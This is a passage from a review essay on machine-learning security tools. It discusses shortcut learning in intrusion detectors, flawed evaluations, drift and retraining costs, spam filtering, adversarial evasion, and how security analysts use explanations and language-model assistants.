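*AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) presents Trustee, software for finding out what a published model has learned. Trustee gives the model many inputs, records its verdicts and fits a decision tree to them. A decision tree is a sequence of simple questions, such as whether a packet is larger than a certain size, that leads to a verdict. If a small tree reproduces most of the model's verdicts, an expert can read the questions and judge whether they relate to attacks.

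For Kitsune, the questions were mainly about how many packets arrived in a given period. The researchers then spaced the attack packets in the recording further apart, and Kitsune's anomaly scores fell into the range it gave to harmless traffic.

Another model, a neural network, distinguished traffic sent through a VPN, an encrypted connection, from other traffic. Its published precision and detection rates were between 99.9 and 100 percent. A decision tree with three questions, each about a single byte near the start of the recording, reproduced all the network's test classifications. The ordinary samples all began with an Ethernet header, which carries hardware addresses, but about 90 percent of the VPN samples had no such header. As a result, the same byte position held a protocol number in most VPN samples and part of a hardware address in the other samples.

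Changing those three bytes did not affect the network's score, because it had also learned other shortcuts. The tree had matched the network's classifications without revealing all of these shortcuts. When Jacobs and colleagues randomised the first 128 of the 784 bytes, the F1 score fell from 0.96 to 0.40, and the network did little better than chance. Part of the fall may be because the altered traffic was unlike anything in the training data.

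Jacobs and colleagues made a more natural change to Heartbleed attacks, which trick a server into sending private data from its memory. A classifier trained on CIC-IDS2017 had detected these attacks perfectly, although a typical test split contained only three examples. In the dataset, the attacker's connections stayed open between messages, which gave them unusual timings. When the researchers used the same attack tool to create 1,000 new examples but closed the connection after each successful attack, the classifier missed all of them.

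A model called nPrintML had an F1 score of 0.999 on CIC-IDS2017. Its most useful features included individual bits of the time-to-live field, because the attacks in the dataset came from outside the network and the harmless traffic came from inside. The same field had distinguished attacks from harmless traffic in the 1999 DARPA data. On traffic from a university campus, the model's average F1 score was 0.28, and it detected none of 1,344 denial-of-service attempts. But the campus labels came from Suricata's alerts, so some of the model's apparent mistakes may have been errors in Suricata's rules.

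Jacobs and colleagues could examine only models whose developers had released enough code and data to reproduce them. They said their few cases do not represent the field. A decision tree without obvious shortcuts also does not prove that the model it explains will work elsewhere.

### Detectors that follow activity on a computer

Some intrusion detectors use a provenance graph, a map of activity on a computer. Each program, file or network connection is a node, and a line joins two nodes when one acts on the other, such as when a program opens a file. The detector learns which patterns are normal and flags departures from them. Researchers hope to use these systems to find patient intruders who avoid known attack patterns, and recent papers report near-perfect detection.

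In *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt eight leading systems in a common framework and concluded that none was ready for practical use. Bilot and Pasquier (2025) summarize this work in *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* and list nine shortcomings, several of which match those that Arp and colleagues found. Researchers carefully tuned their own systems but left competing ones untuned, some used test data when preparing features, and few compared their systems with much simpler ones. Results also varied widely between runs of the same system with identical settings.

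Some scoring methods gave detectors credit for flagging harmless items. Under one common method, every node within two steps of a known attack node counts as malicious. Suppose a malicious program reads a system file that 2,000 ordinary programs also read. The file is one step from the attack and the ordinary programs are two steps away, so all of them count as malicious. A detector that flags all 2,002 nodes would have a precision of 100 percent, but an analyst would find only one malicious program among them. Researchers who checked DARPA's datasets by hand found between 41 and 123 nodes that were part of the attacks, where earlier work had labelled thousands.

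Bilot and colleagues also built a much simpler detector, Velox. It converts the text attached to two connected nodes, such as a file's path and a program's command line, into numbers, and a small neural network predicts what kind of action connects them. A poor prediction suggests unusual activity. In their tests, Velox matched or beat the best existing systems on five of seven DARPA datasets and ran faster.

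As with the boxplot, Velox may have succeeded because the larger systems are needlessly complicated or because the datasets are too easy. Bilot and Pasquier acknowledge the second possibility, since the datasets contain artificial background activity and conspicuous attacks. The same research group developed both Velox and the measure used to compare it with its rivals, so a comparison by outsiders would be stronger evidence. *PIDSMAKER* (Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier, 2026) presents an open-source framework for such comparisons, because earlier studies had used incompatible splits, labels and measures.

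### The same errors with language models

Research on large language models has repeated some of these mistakes. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) reviewed 72 papers from leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024 and found at least one of nine pitfalls in every paper. The reviewed papers discussed only about 16 percent of the instances. Most of them were about finding flaws in software or about the security of language models themselves, so the figures do not apply directly to intrusion detection, spam filtering or malware analysis.

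Data snooping is harder to rule out with language models. Developers train them on enormous amounts of public text and often do not disclose exactly what it includes, so a model may have seen the test questions and answers. Evertz and colleagues found such leakage, at least in part, in 20 papers and considered it likely in another 27. To measure its effect, they trained a model to find vulnerable code. Adding a fifth of the test set to the training data raised the model's F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11.

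But an opportunity for leakage does not prove that it happened. The researchers asked seven language models to complete 100 programmers' notes and 100 pieces of code from a public test set, given the first half of each. None of the models reproduced any of the originals. Some of the 27 suspected papers may therefore have reported sound results.

Spurious correlations have also reappeared. Evertz and colleagues cite earlier work in which models scored highly at finding vulnerable code but could not distinguish a vulnerable function from its patched version. Some researchers let language models label their data without checking the labels.

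A newer problem is that one product name may refer to several versions of a model. Fifty-three of the papers did not identify the version precisely enough for others to repeat the work. In a test, one version of GPT-4 detected 82 percent of hateful posts and another detected 41 percent. If a vendor updates the model behind an assistant, a published accuracy figure may no longer apply, even if the original test was flawless.

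### Better tests and usable tools

A fairer test does not improve the detector it measures. After Pendlebury and colleagues removed the biases from their tests, potential users could see that MaMaDroid's F1 score was closer to 0.3 than to 0.99, but the detector missed as much malware as before. Arp and colleagues also accept that researchers cannot always avoid the pitfalls, because realistic data may be unavailable and some attacks would be unethical to try on a live network.

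Tests also influence what researchers build. Bilot and Pasquier argue that some detectors produce alerts with tens of thousands of nodes because the scoring methods gave researchers no reason to make the alerts smaller. Their group designed another detector, Orthrus, to find the few nodes that matter. According to *ORTHRUS* (2025), it would leave analysts with several orders of magnitude fewer nodes to inspect than earlier systems did. This is a step towards a usable tool, but the evidence comes from DARPA's staged attacks, not from a working security centre.

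People adopted learned spam filters even though the early results came from only a few users' mail, which suggests that flawed tests alone do not keep a tool out of use. Anyone who doubted the published figures could try a filter for a week and look through the spam folder. Security teams, by contrast, seldom know what an intrusion detector has missed, so they have to rely more on published tests and have more reason to be wary when those tests turn out to be wrong.

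## Changing attacks and the cost of keeping a detector current

A detector that did well in a fair test usually gets worse after its release, because its training data stay the same while the files, messages and traffic it examines keep changing. Researchers refer to this change as drift. It is one reason the detectors in *TESSERACT* scored so much lower when tested on samples newer than their training data.

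Some drift comes from legitimate changes rather than from attackers. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) points out that Android gains new functions and app developers change their habits. Similarly, if a company moves its files to a new online service, its anomaly detector will suddenly receive a lot of legitimate traffic unlike anything in its training data. New attacks also appear, including malware families with no close relatives in the training data. Attackers also react to detectors. According to *Trident* (2026), malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools, which can show them before release whether the programs will raise an alarm.

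### How quickly detection falls

Haque and colleagues collected more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015. They trained four common types of classifier on apps from 2013 and 2014, then tested them on later apps without any updates. The one with the best overall scores had these average results:

| Test apps | Malware missed | Harmless apps wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
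| 2013–2014, months kept out of training | about 2% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The false positive rate fell while the detector missed more and more malware. A team that judged it only by its false alarms would have thought it was improving. With an anomaly detector, false alarms are more likely to rise as it becomes outdated, because new but legitimate activity triggers them.

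The F1 score dropped sharply from 2016 to 2017, recovered somewhat between 2019 and 2022, and dropped again from 2023 to 2024. But Haque and colleagues could not find enough malware for 2017 or for 2023 onwards, and a smaller share of malware lowers precision, and therefore F1, even if the detector is no worse. The percentage of malware missed does not depend on how much of the data is malware. On an older Android collection, the same type of classifier missed 22 percent of malware one year after its training data, 48 percent after two years and an average of 45 percent over the following four.

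Over a few months, a detector may hardly decay. Joyce and colleagues trained a model on a year of files from EMBER2024 and tested it on files from the next 12 weeks. It detected 94.5 percent of the malware at a 1 percent false positive rate. When they limited the malware in the test to the 2,709 files from families absent from the training data, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.90, while similar models scored above 0.99 on the full test. Part of that difference comes from the base rate, since these files made up less than 1 percent of the smaller test. They concluded that their model detected new versions of known families well but new families less well.

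### The upkeep cycle

Someone has to notice that a detector is getting worse, obtain labels for recent items, retrain the model, test the new version and release it. Noticing is difficult because a missed attack raises no alert. Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, proposed a stability score, which measures how far the features in the training data still indicate the same thing in newer data. They check whether each feature points towards malware, towards harmless software or reliably towards neither in each dataset. A feature that points the same way in both adds one to the total. A feature that reverses, or that points towards malware or harmless software in only one dataset, subtracts one. The score is the total divided by the number of features.

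Suppose a detector uses 100 features, of which 60 keep their direction, 10 reverse, 15 are informative in only one period and 15 in neither. Its stability score is (60 − 10 − 15) / 100 = 0.35. In Minnei and colleagues' experiments, higher stability tended to accompany a higher F1 score (correlation 0.58 on Android and 0.72 on Windows). Calculating stability requires labels for the new data, so the score can help explain a decline, but teams without recent labels can't use it as a warning.

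A detector can also pass doubtful items to people instead of classifying them itself. *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and D'Onghia, 2025) describes modern malware detection systems as combining this practice with monthly labelling. An increase in doubtful items is a useful warning, but it also creates extra work for the specialists who examine them.

Labelling new samples is usually the most expensive part of keeping a detector current. Antivirus verdicts are cheaper than an expert's analysis, but they take time to stabilise, so Joyce and colleagues waited for later scans before labelling EMBER2024. A company that waited as long before every update would always be training its detector on old malware.

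Developers can save labour by asking experts to label only the most useful items, a method called active learning. In a simple version, the program calculates |2*f* − 1| for each new file, where *f* is the model's estimated probability that the file is malicious. A file with *f* = 0.52 gets 0.04 and one with *f* = 0.97 gets 0.94. The expert labels the files with the lowest values, because the model is least sure about them. Self-labelling involves no expert; the program treats the model's most confident verdicts as correct and trains on them.

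Minnei and colleagues compared these approaches on Windows files with monthly updates and on Android apps with quarterly updates. The table shows average detection rates at a 1 percent false positive rate for one type of model, a random forest. BADGE is an active learning method that picks a varied set of files that the model is unsure about.

| Update method | Share of new files labelled | Windows | Android |
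|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | none | 56.6% | 71.9% |
| Self-labelling of 10% of files | none | 52.1% | 71.8% |
| Files chosen by BADGE | 1% | 69.0% | 74.4% |
| Files chosen at random | 10% | 79.0% | 76.0% |
| Files chosen by BADGE | 10% | 84.8% | 80.6% |
| All files | 100% | 86.7% | 83.1% |

On Windows, labelling a well-chosen tenth of the files gave almost the same result as labelling all of them. Self-labelling alone was worse than leaving the model as it was, because the model was retrained on its own confident mistakes. It did help when added to expert labels covering no more than about 2 percent of the files. *ADAPT* (2025), which presents a more elaborate form of self-labelling, reports that it can delay the effects of drift but that real labels may eventually become necessary.

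Labelling a tenth of the files can still be a lot of work. The Windows collection has 1.5 million files from two yearly releases, so a tenth of an average month is about 6,000 files. If each took an expert ten minutes, labelling them would take 1,000 hours a month, or about six people working full time. The experiment also used labels that came with the datasets, so it did not include the delays and mistakes of real analysts. Some of the drift came from how the data were put together, because files were sampled differently for the two Windows releases.

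Fewer labels can be enough when the data change slowly. *CITADEL* (2025) reports an F1 score of 90.2 percent on one Android collection with 50 labelled apps a month, and 93.5 percent with 400. On two collections that each covered more than a decade, 400 labels a month gave F1 scores of 77.6 and 44.9 percent.

Once the labels are ready, engineers retrain the model. If they use only the new examples, it may stop recognising older malware, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Minnei and colleagues avoided this by keeping all the old examples, but a company that does the same has to store and process more data every month. Engineers then have to test the retrained model on harmless files as well as malicious ones, because a model that catches more malware may also start blocking a program that thousands of customers use.

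### Where the right answers come from

The same cycle costs very different amounts in the three jobs:

| Step | Large mail provider | Antivirus company | Team running its own network detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the decay | Users report spam and rescue wanted mail | Customers, analysts and other vendors find errors | Analysts see false alarms, but may learn of missed attacks late or never |
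| Obtain labels | Users supply them as they sort their mail | Specialists and automated systems label new files every day | Analysts investigate traffic on one network |
| Retrain and test | Central staff | Central staff | The same small team, or an outside supplier |
| Release | On the provider's own servers | To customers' computers | On the organisation's own equipment |

A mail provider gets most of its labels from people who report messages as spam just to tidy their inboxes, and one person's report can help protect everyone else. Some people wrongly report newsletters they signed up for, but there are enough labels that a few mistakes matter little.

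Antivirus companies have to pay for more of the labelling, but the benefit is widely shared because an expert's decision about one file applies wherever that file turns up. The companies also exchange new malware with one another, as Joyce and colleagues note.

A security team has far fewer attacks to learn from. The security centre that Teuwen and Zambon studied reported only about three incidents a month across two customers, while the smallest labelling budget in *CITADEL* was 50 apps a month. Analysts do label many alerts as harmless when they close them, but they close most alerts without a full investigation. In a study of network rules at a security centre, Vermeer and van Eeten found that only 1.2 percent of alerts merited a closer look. Of the resulting incidents, 16 percent were false positives and 9 percent carried a significant risk to the client.

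Sharing labels for network traffic would help less than sharing labels for files does. A malicious program is malicious on any computer, but whether network traffic is suspicious often depends on the company. A supplier that retrains one model for many customers still needs each customer to say what is normal on its own network.

The people who supply labels may also have their own interests. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning. One reported that a partner's employees, who felt threatened by automation, had stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data. Another described a case with no attacker, in which a badly configured filter let one very common malware family dominate the training data and the new model performed worse than the previous one.

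### Editing a rule and retraining a model

When a rule starts to raise false alarms, an analyst can read it, add an exception and check the new version against recorded traffic. The edit affects only items that the old or the new version matches. But retraining a model can change the verdict on any item, including many that the old model classified correctly. Engineers therefore have to test the whole model again even if they wanted to fix only one mistake.

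Rules also go out of date. A rule that looks for a particular malicious address becomes useless when the attacker moves, but it usually just stops matching and makes no work for the team. Vermeer and van Eeten found that most rules are never modified and that teams delete only a few, apart from periodic purges of some rulesets. Many security teams instead buy rulesets from a supplier, which adds rules for new threats, and write some of their own. Rules can therefore take less work to maintain than a model, even when there are thousands of them, but the team depends on someone else to notice a new attack and describe it.

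The security company CrowdStrike updates the machine-learned models in its software for individual computers only when it releases a new version of the software, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). It sends out other detection content through a separate channel, so it can respond quickly to a new attack without waiting for a new model.

Quick updates are also risky. Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024) reports that a faulty CrowdStrike update on 19 July 2024 affected 8.5 million Windows devices and disrupted airlines, banks and healthcare. The devices at risk were those that received it within a 78-minute period. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that, ten days after the update, about 99 percent of the company's Windows sensors were back online.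 The error was in the rapid response content, not in a learned model, so detection updates need careful testing even when they do not involve machine learning. An analyst's edit for one network can do much less damage, and the analyst is there to undo it.

### The contest between spammers and filters

Spam filtering has dealt with adapting attackers for longer than almost any other use of machine learning. In a 1998 paper, Sahami and colleagues favored learned filters partly because junk mail changes. Spammers then changed their wording, formats and sending addresses, and some of their mail got through. Filter developers added new kinds of evidence and retrained their models. Google was still adding models to Gmail more than twenty years after the 1998 paper, so neither side has won. People kept using the filters throughout.

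Large services now use several layers of defence rather than depending on one model that reads the content. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, describe Facebook's defences against spam, which one of them knew from working at Meta. The system first checks whether a program rather than a person is acting, then whether the account is genuine, then whether its behaviour resembles a spammer's. Only the last layer judges the content. Each layer can combine learned models with rules. A spammer has to get past every layer, and one who fails usually can't tell which layer blocked the attempt.

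The spam business also depends on volume. If a filter update stops most of a campaign, the spammer loses money even though some messages arrive, whereas an intruder may need to get in only once. That spam filters have lasted so long is therefore good evidence that a learned detector can remain useful against people who adapt to it, but it does not show that one would stop a determined intruder.

### Attacks computed against a model

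Academic research has concentrated on a more mathematical kind of adaptation. If a detector is a neural network, someone with a copy of it can calculate the gradient, which measures how much a small change to each input feature would raise or lower the detector's score. In principle, an attacker could use the gradient to find a small change that makes the detector classify a malicious item as harmless. Researchers call the altered item an adversarial example. They also study poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data.

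Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks on machine learning or defences against those attacks, published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 89 percent considered only deep learning and 63 percent tested their methods on images. Only 5 percent dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection, and a fifth ran experiments on real systems. More than a quarter did not mention costs, although costs largely determine what attackers and defenders do.

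Results from adversarial attacks on images do not carry over easily to security. A photograph can be altered slightly and still look the same, but an altered program has to run and altered traffic has to reach its destination. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that the features of network traffic depend heavily on one another, and that an outsider cannot access the model or query it freely. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) takes a similar view, especially of systems whose models keep changing. Regular retraining may therefore make computed attacks harder as well as countering drift.

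### What attackers have been seen doing

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for adversarial examples in the records of a commercial phishing detector, which uses several image classifiers to spot web pages that imitate well-known companies. In July 2022, the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to analysts. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these pages until they had found 100 that looked like deliberate evasion. Most of the others were the result of ordinary drift, in which pages no longer resemble the training data, for instance because a company has a new logo.

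The 100 suspicious pages showed simple visual changes, some of which phishers have used for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone had computed these changes from a gradient, but acknowledged that they could not prove it. Their sample also came only from pages the detector was uncertain about. If an attack had made the detector confident that a page was harmless, nobody would have sent that page to an analyst.

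In a 2021 competition, contestants tried to get ten phishing pages past seven learned detectors. Four teams succeeded with every page and every detector. The winners sent the fewest queries to the detectors, 320, but made their last submission on day 42, the final day. The third-placed contestant, working alone, finished on day 12 with 608 queries. The winners had waited to see how others did, so the dates do not measure their effort exactly. Still, researchers who count only queries would miss much of the time and expertise an attack takes.

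Surveys have found few attacks on models. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 17.3 percent of respondents had seen someone or something circumvent an AI system, but only five replies described an attack on machine learning itself, three of them evasion and two poisoning. Two of the evasion cases were errors by self-driving vehicles, and the respondents who reported them doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. Other replies described stolen computing power or data breaches, or were too vague to classify.

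Respondents who thought poisoning was irrelevant most often said that outsiders could not reach their training data. About half of all respondents thought an attack on their AI systems in the next year was unlikely. The respondents came from many industries, and only 15 worked in IT security. Those 15 rated evasion as significantly more relevant than the others did, which makes sense because attackers try to get past security products.

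Attacks may be more common than the low number of reports suggests. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) presents interviews with 28 organisations, most of which lacked the tools to detect or respond to attacks on their models. Later papers sometimes repeat earlier claims without adding new observations. For example, *A No-Defense Defense* (2026) cites Apruzzese for its statement that there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients.

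### How much should robustness count?

Rieck made robustness one of the five requirements for a learned security tool, and there is a good argument for treating it as a precondition for trust. A detector's average accuracy on past attacks is weak evidence of how it will perform against someone trying to defeat it. Attackers may have ignored the mathematical methods only because simpler ones still work. If defenders block the simple methods, or the mathematical ones become easier to use, a detector that once seemed adequate could fail without warning.

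Rieck also helped organise a 2022 Dagstuhl research seminar on the subject. Its description, *Security of Machine Learning* (2022), notes that most proposed defences rely on heuristics and have no formal guarantees of how they will perform in use. The seminar also covered which attacks were likely in practice. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has six authors, and five of them took part, so the two sides of this debate overlap.

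Sommer and Paxson argued in 2010 that other problems should come before attacks tailored to a learned detector. Exploiting the details of a particular detector takes time and expertise, and most attackers go after whatever is vulnerable instead of one chosen victim. In many settings, they thought, an operator would suffer more from false alarms and from results that nobody could interpret. Few practitioners name robustness as a reason for choosing a tool. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, making a similar point. He asked "why prioritize this one?" when many attacks that are more common already get past detectors.

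The evidence so far supports Sommer and Paxson on computed attacks, at least for most organisations. Attackers still matter, since low-effort changes fooled a commercial phishing detector and skilled contestants beat seven others. A defence against gradient-based attacks may do nothing to stop either. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also found it unclear how the standard academic test of robustness applies to deployed systems, and noted that attackers have other methods.

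How much an organisation should spend on robustness depends on how soon it can discover and correct the first successful evasion. A mail provider may learn of one from users within hours and retrain its filter. A company targeted by a skilled intruder may not find out for months, so it has more reason to test its detector against deliberate attempts to evade it before relying on it.

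## What an analyst needs in order to act on an alert

An analyst who receives an alert has to decide what happened, whether it matters and what to do about it. Many learned detectors supply only a score or a label, so the analyst still has to work out most of this even when the detector is right. Sommer and Paxson called this problem the semantic gap in 2010.

### One alert told two ways

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a real alert from a university's security operations centre. A machine on the university's network had made an encrypted connection to an address made up of four common words followed by "trycloudflare.com". Cloudflare tunnels use such addresses to let people on the internet reach a program on a machine they could not otherwise connect to.

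An anomaly detector might report such a connection like this: "Traffic from this machine did not match the normal profile. Anomaly score: 0.93."

An analyst could do much more with an account like this: "At 14:01 on 6 July, a student's laptop connected to a Cloudflare tunnel. Attackers sometimes use these tunnels to control machines they have broken into, but students also set them up for their own projects. Ask the owner whether they set up the tunnel, and disconnect the laptop if they did not."

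Both versions are invented. The real alert came from a rule and fell somewhere between them. It included the time, the network addresses, the suspicious domain, an explanation of what the tunnels are for, the name of a group of attackers that uses them, and a request for the centre to confirm that the traffic was legitimate. It did not identify the machine's owner, so an analyst had to look up which device was using the internal address at that moment and then who had registered the device.

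The person who writes a detection rule can give analysts background on its alerts because they know what the pattern might mean, but nobody has worked out in advance what an anomaly might be.

A spam verdict requires much less analysis. The response is nearly always to move the message to the spam folder, and the recipient can check the verdict by reading the message. People may also accept the verdict without an explanation. *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment on spam detection in which participants often agreed with the model whatever its explanation showed. The number of features in the explanation made no significant difference.

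Software can block a file based on its malware score, but an analyst still needs to know how the file arrived, whether someone had already opened a copy and what the attacker wanted. With an intrusion alert, even the immediate response is uncertain. The analyst might block an address, disconnect a server, reset a password, phone an employee or do nothing, and the wrong choice could interrupt the organisation's work or leave an intruder in the network.

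### What practitioners look for in a tool

Many researchers have assumed that security teams avoid learned detectors mainly because they cannot see how the models reach their verdicts. Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, in *Everybody’s Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (2023), tested this assumption by interviewing 18 practitioners for about an hour each. Fourteen had used or designed machine-learning tools, and ten used them together with rules. The interviewees mentioned five properties that affected their choice of tool, and each person could name several:

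| Property | Meaning | Interviewees who named it |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | The tool classifies events correctly | 10 |
| Usability | People can set it up, understand its output and use it in their work | 10 |
| Efficiency | It does not waste time, data or computing power | 9 |
| Adaptability | People can adjust it to a new network or new threats | 5 |
| Robustness | It withstands deliberate attempts to evade or corrupt it | 4 |

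Usability matters, but no more often than accuracy does. The interviewees thought machine learning was good at finding subtle patterns and might miss fewer attacks, but they complained about its false positives. One manager said customers who found the false positives annoying would get rid of a tool immediately. They were more forgiving about missed attacks, partly because every tool misses some and another tool might catch them.

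Thirteen of the 18 found machine-learning tools hard to use in some respect, and four found them usable. Seven said rules were easy to use, and two mentioned problems using them. One manager said "ML for most people is like a check engine light," which shows that something is wrong but leaves the driver to find out what.

Rules were not always easy to interpret, however. The same manager said that analysts who could not understand an alert would look for the person who wrote the signature. A researcher checked both rules and models by running them on historical data, because it was hard to predict what either would flag. These accounts weaken the argument that teams prefer rules because they can read and repair them, except in the case of short rules that a team wrote itself.

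Mink and colleagues did not try to produce representative figures. Seven of the interviewees were managers and only two were security analysts, so the study is weak evidence of how people who triage alerts all day would rank the five properties. It does show that practitioners give reasons besides lack of explanation for rejecting a tool.

### Explaining a model and explaining an event

Mink and colleagues also showed the interviewees four kinds of explanation: the features that most influenced a verdict, the model's confidence, similar examples from the past, and earlier events involving the same file or address. Between 14 and 16 people thought each kind would help, while two thought none would be enough.

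Ten of the interviewees wanted explanations to help them check whether the model was working correctly, and nine wanted explanations to help them understand the security event. An explanation can serve one purpose but not the other. For example, six people said they would use a confidence score to check the model, but nobody mentioned using one to understand an event.

Suppose a learned detector had flagged the Cloudflare connection. An explanation of the model might list the destination's rarity and the domain name's length as the two most important features. A developer could use that list to look for shortcuts like the ones Jacobs and colleagues found in network models, but an analyst would still need to know whose machine was involved and what the tunnel was for.

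Interviewees wanted explanations that connected an alert to earlier attacks, laid events out on a timeline or identified the addresses and ports to block. They also thought that a wrong explanation could lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack, and that a wrong instruction could do more damage than a vague one. One manager saw little need for suggested actions because their centre already had approved attack response procedures.

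Opinions differed even on confidence scores. One manager wanted a person to investigate every verdict with a score below 70 percent. A researcher said that a score like 72 percent makes security people nervous because they want a definite answer.

Some detectors use events as their features, so an explanation of the model can also explain the event. *PROVEX* (2025) adds explanations to a detector that uses a provenance graph, a map of activity on a computer. In its example, a web server starts a command shell, which reads a file of user accounts and then sends data to an outside address. The explanation marks the first step as new to the detector. An analyst could recognise this sequence as a likely break-in and would know which machine to examine. But the developers did not test the explanations on analysts at work. Their evidence that analysts would benefit is their own assessment and feedback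 from their peers.

### Scores that analysts misread

For *An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning Based Tools* (2020), Oesch, Bridges and colleagues watched six US Navy analysts use two tools on a test network with about 1,000 addresses. One was a commercial malware detector that scored files from 1 (harmless) to 10 (malicious). The other, Situ, gave network traffic an anomaly score. For each tool, the researchers attacked the network for 75 minutes, planting a program on one machine, scanning others, stealing an administrator's credentials, moving to another machine and copying data out.

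The analysts had little trouble using the malware scores to pick out malicious files, even if they did not know where the scores came from. They did not necessarily trust the scores, though. The detector also displayed a confidence level, which was always 100 percent, and one analyst asked, "Why trust this score?"

Situ's anomaly scores caused more confusion. One analyst looked only at scores above a certain value and ignored events that involved little data. Another checked which part of the model had contributed most to a score but relied mainly on the addresses involved. The researchers had explained the scores beforehand and answered questions, yet only one of the six analysts later claimed to understand how Situ calculated them. Some did not distinguish anomalous activity from malicious activity.

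Oesch and colleagues counted how often analysts mistook harmless activity for an attack. On average, these mistakes made up 57 percent of an analyst's conclusions with Situ and 28 percent with the malware detector. The analysts identified similar numbers of attack steps, 15 with Situ and 17 with the malware detector. The study was not designed to compare the tools, and its six analysts reached only a few conclusions each. Still, the higher error rate with Situ would be expected if anomaly scores require more interpretation than malware scores.

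The analysts' comments on whether they would use the two tools at work were overwhelmingly positive. They had a better overall impression of Situ, partly because the malware detector's interface frustrated them. However, an hour with a new tool is too short to tell whether they would still use it after several months of false alarms.

### An explanation tool that few analysts opened

Nyre-Yu and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States added explanations to a classifier for PDF files and macros, which are small programs embedded in documents. A team of 11 analysts already used the classifier. The explanations came from TreeSHAP, which divides a model's score among the features of a file.

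Suppose the average file scores 0.2 and the method has to account for two features of a file that scores 0.9. Feature A alone would raise the score from 0.2 to 0.5, and feature B alone would raise it to 0.3. A adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes after B, so its share is the average of the two, 0.45. B adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes after A, so its share is 0.25. The shares add up to 0.7, the difference between this file's score and the average file's. The Sandia tool displayed the ten most influential features as bars, red for those that pointed towards malware and green for those that pointed towards a harmless file.

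These numbers describe the model, but an analyst may not be able to relate them to the file. One feature, "pdf text keyword view", could mean several things to someone who had not built the model. The tool also did not show which part of the PDF produced the feature's value.

Nyre-Yu and colleagues recorded analysts' work for 36 days before introducing the new explanation tool and for 43 days afterwards. Over both periods, the classifier triggered 2,834 alerts, and analysts promoted 17 of them for further investigation. They opened an older form of explanation for 2 of the 9 alerts promoted before the change, and the new form for 2 of the 8 promoted after it. Only one analyst answered the survey about trust, so the study could not measure whether the explanations increased trust.

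Part of the problem was that the classifier's verdict appeared in the analysts' main system, while the explanation was inside a menu in another program. The researchers held a training session, but some analysts missed it. The researchers also concluded that they had misunderstood the analysts' job. Analysts had several sources of evidence, including the suspicious file itself, and finding out why one detector had flagged it was not necessarily the quickest way to decide. The analysts also seemed to trust the classifier already. In 15 of the 16 promoted cases where it gave a definite verdict, they agreed with it, and the remaining case was still under investigation.

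The researchers then interviewed three people who maintained the classifier or supported that work. They had reason to question individual verdicts because they needed to find mistakes and choose new training examples. They were more interested in the explanations than the analysts were, but they also wanted changes, including a confidence score and clear definitions of the features.

The experiment covered 17 cases at one organisation, so it cannot show that explanations are useless to analysts. A better display in the main system might have led to more use. But *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites a similar finding by Rastogi and colleagues that generic explanation techniques often fail analysts, who have little time and need something short they can act on.

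### What analysts ask language models

A language model might help close the semantic gap because it can describe an event in ordinary sentences. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts mostly used the model to understand technical material and improve their writing, and rarely asked it to decide whether something was an attack.

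*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that about 31 percent of the queries concerned commands, such as what a line of code found on a customer's machine would do, and 22 percent involved writing or editing text. The survey also reports that 41 percent of the interactions were one-off conversations. An analyst who gets a quick explanation of an unfamiliar command can continue the investigation with the usual tools.

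CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study*, a statement from the Australian research agency, describes analysts as preferring evidence and context that support their own decisions. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend that AI assistants present evidence rather than recommendations during investigations. However, the trial's setup may explain some of this preference. GPT-4 had no access to the internet or the company's security systems, and company policy prohibited analysts from giving it confidential data, so they could hardly have asked it for a well-founded verdict on a customer's network. The analysts had also volunteered for the trial, and a few of them sent a large share of the queries.

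### An assistant that gathers the evidence

Banstola and colleagues studied a language-model assistant that had access to a university centre's systems. Over 14 months, two of the researchers worked as analysts in the centre and built the assistant to fit the work they found there. Other analysts could use it during the last four months.

The assistant first retrieves the alert's full ticket. It checks any outside address against services that list malicious ones, searches the centre's logs for the internal machine involved, finds out which device was using that machine's address, and looks up the owner. It then drafts a report with a verdict, a recommendation and supporting evidence. It can read the centre's records but cannot change anything, so a mistaken search wastes time but doesn't disconnect anyone. The language model runs on the centre's own hardware, which keeps names and network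 details inside the university.

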